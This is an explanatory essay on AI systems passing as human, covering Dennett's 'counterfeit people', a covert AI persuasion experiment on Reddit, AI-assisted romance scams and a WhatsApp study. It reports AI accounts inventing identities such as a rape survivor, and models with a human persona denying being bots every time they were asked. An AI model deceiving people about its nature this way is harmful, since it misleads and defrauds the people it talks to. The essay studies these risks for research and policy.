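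Dennett wanted to outlaw both making counterfeit people and "passing along" those that others had made. He proposed a watermark like the one that protects most of the world's banknotes. Phones and computers would warn users about fakes, and anyone who disabled the watermark would face "horrific penalties."

Some readers thought Dennett had undermined his own philosophy. He had long held that a system has beliefs to the extent that treating it as having them helps predict what it does. These readers asked why a chatbot would be counterfeit if it is useful to treat it as a person. Another reader replied that Dennett had never equated having beliefs with being a person, which answers the objection. The harm doesn't depend on the philosophy either. If a man falls in love with a nurse from Leeds who doesn't exist, he has been deceived, whether a person or a machine wrote the messages.

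Schliesser (2023) called the essay "alarmist" in *Counterfeit digital persons*. Whether it was alarmist depends largely on how well such systems deceive and persuade people in practice.

Jones and Bergen use Dennett's phrase "counterfeit people" to explain why their results matter even if the test doesn't measure intelligence. They suggest that models could replace people in jobs that involve brief conversations, and could also replace strangers, friends and romantic partners. People might then neglect real relationships, and whoever controls the models could influence their users. Some of these harms don't require deception, since people who use companion chatbots usually know they are talking to a machine and may still neglect their friends. Jones and Bergen expect the worst harms when people don't know.

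### Undisclosed accounts on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion there, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view.

The researchers' unpublished summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three kinds of reply. The first came from models given only the post. The second came from models also given another model's estimates of the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, based on their earlier posts. The third came from a model trained on replies that had already earned deltas. For each reply, the software produced 16 drafts and chose one, and a researcher checked it for harmful content.

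The three kinds of reply earned deltas 17, 18 and 9 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for human users. The comparison favours the AI, because the human figure includes hasty replies, while each AI reply was the best of 16 candidates. The researchers also excluded more than half of the 1,061 posts they had answered, because the posts were later deleted. Even so, the personalised replies did better than about 99 per cent of the forum's regular users.

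The researchers add that no user raised a concern that AI had written the comments. This is weaker evidence than a verdict in a Turing test, since people who suspect a bot may say nothing. But it does show that the accounts met little resistance in a place where people expect to argue.

Posing as human also allowed the accounts to give false testimony. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. A chatbot that admits to being one can still make a good argument about sexual assault, but it can't claim to be a survivor. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments, which the forum's moderators later released. It found that 43 per cent claimed a personal identity and 65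 per cent appealed to first-hand experience.

Nobody knows how much of the effect came from such claims, because the experiment had no replies that readers knew came from an AI. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but declined to block publication.

A later field experiment gives some reason to doubt Dennett's fear of mass persuasion. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) gave some participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. After eight weeks, their views shifted by only 0.034 standard deviations. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly shifted views by 0.36, about ten times as much. Participants knew they were talking to a chatbot but not that it was trying to persuade them, so the experiment doesn't show what a machine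 posing as a person could do. But it suggests that results from a forum where people ask to have their minds changed may not carry over to ordinary life.

### Fraud by conversation

In a romance-baiting scam, a fraudster spends weeks building a friendship or romance by text, then steers the victim towards a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in these operations in Southeast Asia, many of them trafficking victims forced into the work by gangs. In one operation of about 300 people, 87 per cent of the staff found targets and won their trust, and the rest included the senior staff who took the money.

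All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT daily, mainly to translate messages, polish them or draft replies. None described a scam that AI ran from start to finish, and insiders said forced labour was still cheaper. The interviews are therefore stronger evidence of people sending messages written with AI than of AI passing as a person on its own.

Gressel and colleagues tested the second possibility on 22 volunteers. They told the volunteers that they would spend at least 15 minutes a day for a week getting to know each of two strangers over WhatsApp. One stranger was a trained member of university staff and the other an AI system. On the last day, each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded about ten people (46 per cent) and the human about four (18 per cent). Volunteers also reported trusting the AI more, and one called its company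 "almost addictive".

The sample was small, and the two partners recommended different apps. The human partners had only six hours of training, so an experienced criminal might have done better. Installing an app is a much smaller step than handing over savings. Still, the AI kept up a false identity for a week with people who didn't know to look for one.

Asking the machine directly would not have helped. Gressel and colleagues gave three commercial models from 2024 and 2025 a human persona, then asked questions such as "Are you a bot?" 20 times each. The models never admitted to being bots. A simple instruction to stay in character overrode companies' efforts to train them to be honest about being machines.

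### Imitating a particular person

A fraudster who can imitate the victim's friend doesn't need to spend weeks earning trust. Wellyanto and colleagues had an AI imitate one of the paper's authors. Most of the judges picked the real man, but they had known him for between 2 and 13 years and were trying to pick the right person. They did not know that an AI was playing, and when asked afterwards, only 6 of the 20 said they had suspected it.

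Friends who caught the system noticed that it overdid his habits, using too many emojis and repeating "Yo bruh". They also noticed that it let an insult pass when he would have pushed back. When friends imitated one another, interrogators picked the right person in only 17 of 30 rounds, which could easily be chance.

The system used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 Google model, without special training, and cost about four cents a reply. It needed the author's old messages, a personality questionnaire and a short autobiography. Anyone who breaks into a messaging account can get the messages, but an impostor would rarely have the questionnaire or autobiography. Wellyanto and colleagues expect a system that can fool a suspicious judge to do better in everyday life, where people assume that others are who they claim to be. They propose a procedure like a copyright takedown notice for people who discover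 an unauthorised copy of themselves.

### Real people under suspicion

Dennett's prediction about trust is harder to test, but there is some limited evidence from a crisis helpline in India, where trained human counsellors wrote the replies without AI. *Are you an AI?* (Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) examined 75,777 of the helpline's WhatsApp conversations and found that the share in which the client suspected an AI rose from 0.8 per cent in June 2024 to 2.6 per cent in March 2025.

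Clients most often became suspicious when a counsellor didn't answer a question directly, repeated phrases or sounded impersonal. Some may have been reacting to the helpline's automated opening messages. Most counsellors assured the client that they were human, which reduced the suspicion in 55 per cent of those cases. But this remedy is unreliable, because a machine posing as a person would give the same assurance. One of Gressel and colleagues' volunteers also asked whether they were talking to a human, and believed the answer.

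Telling people to be more suspicious would make this problem worse. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 strangers online are bots, and that people judge strangers as accurately as interrogators judged GPT-4 and real people in the two-party test. They would accuse 46 of the 100 bots and 297 of the 900 humans of being bots, so 87 per cent of the accusations would be false.

### Why a failed test offers little protection

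In the WhatsApp study, the AI earned more trust than the human partner over a week. But when the researchers then revealed that one of the two partners was an AI and asked which, 20 of the 22 volunteers got it right. In a three-party test, that would have given the AI a win rate of 9 per cent, well below ELIZA's, and it would have failed at every pass mark.

Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, since people reinterpret odd moments once they know the truth. Hindsight may explain why the answer felt obvious, but the volunteers could not have chosen so accurately unless the conversations contained real clues, which they had missed earlier because nobody had given them a reason to look.

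Unlike a judge in a Turing test, the target of a scam gets no warning that they may be talking to a machine, has no second witness to compare, and wants a friend or a good investment rather than a correct verdict. A fraudster also doesn't need to fool half of the targets, since deceiving 1 per cent of 10,000 people leaves 100 victims. There is therefore reason to worry about scams if a machine passes the test, and little reassurance if it fails.

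Better measurements would start with people who don't know they are in a test, within the limits of research ethics:

- **Unprompted suspicion.** Researchers would count how many people suspect a machine before anyone mentions one, and run the same study with human partners to find the rate of false alarms. Wellyanto and colleagues had no such comparison.
- **Time to suspicion.** *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026) let people talk to an AI on a call without identifying it at the outset, then asked how long they took to realise. Answers ranged from under ten seconds to never. The question itself reveals the secret, however, so it would be better to record suspicion during the call.
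- **Behaviour.** The share of people who install the app or send the money matters more than what they believe about their partner.
- **The effect of disclosure.** Some participants would talk to the same system with a clear label. The difference between the groups would show how much depends on passing as human.

The last of these is the most important and the most neglected. Neither the Reddit experiment nor the WhatsApp study included it, so they show that a hidden AI can influence people, but not how much of that influence depends on hiding it. Hiding the AI may contribute little when it only offers arguments. Shah and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Gallegos and others titled *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. A label would presumably reduce the AI's influence more in a fake romance.

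### Disclosure laws

Lawmakers have mostly chosen disclosure over the ban that Dennett wanted. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act covers AI systems that interact directly with people. Providers must design these systems so that people learn, no later than the start of the interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. The duty doesn't apply if this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", or to certain systems that the law authorises for detecting and investigating crime.

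This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The EU amended the Act a few days earlier, but according to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the changes left Article 50 largely alone. They moved most of the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and some to August 2028. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) and the law firm COBALT confirm that the transparency rules took effect on schedule. However, Reed Smith explains that providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking AI-generated content in a machine-readable form. This marking is the closest thing in the Act to Dennett's watermark.

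California has two narrower laws. SB 1001, in force since July 2019, forbids using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Anyone who clearly discloses that the bot is a bot is not liable. SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to give clear notice that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also repeat the reminder at least every three hours during a continuing conversation.

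None of these rules depends on whether a system has passed a Turing test. The EU's exception for obvious cases and California's "reasonable person" standard come closest, since both depend on what someone would believe. But they concern an ordinary user in a particular setting, who has no human witness to compare with the chatbot, so a chatbot that loses every three-party game could still need a label.

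The laws also leave gaps. SB 1001 would probably not have covered most of the Reddit comments, which weren't selling anything or seeking votes. A scam worker who copies ChatGPT's replies into a chat is a human sender, so a disclosure duty on systems that interact directly with people may not apply. Criminals will also ignore disclosure rules. Gressel and colleagues therefore want AI companies to enforce disclosure in the models themselves, so that an instruction to play a human could not override it. That would stop people from using those models for scams of this kind, but it would also rule out harmless role-play and most Turing tests. It would not affect models that criminals can download and modify.
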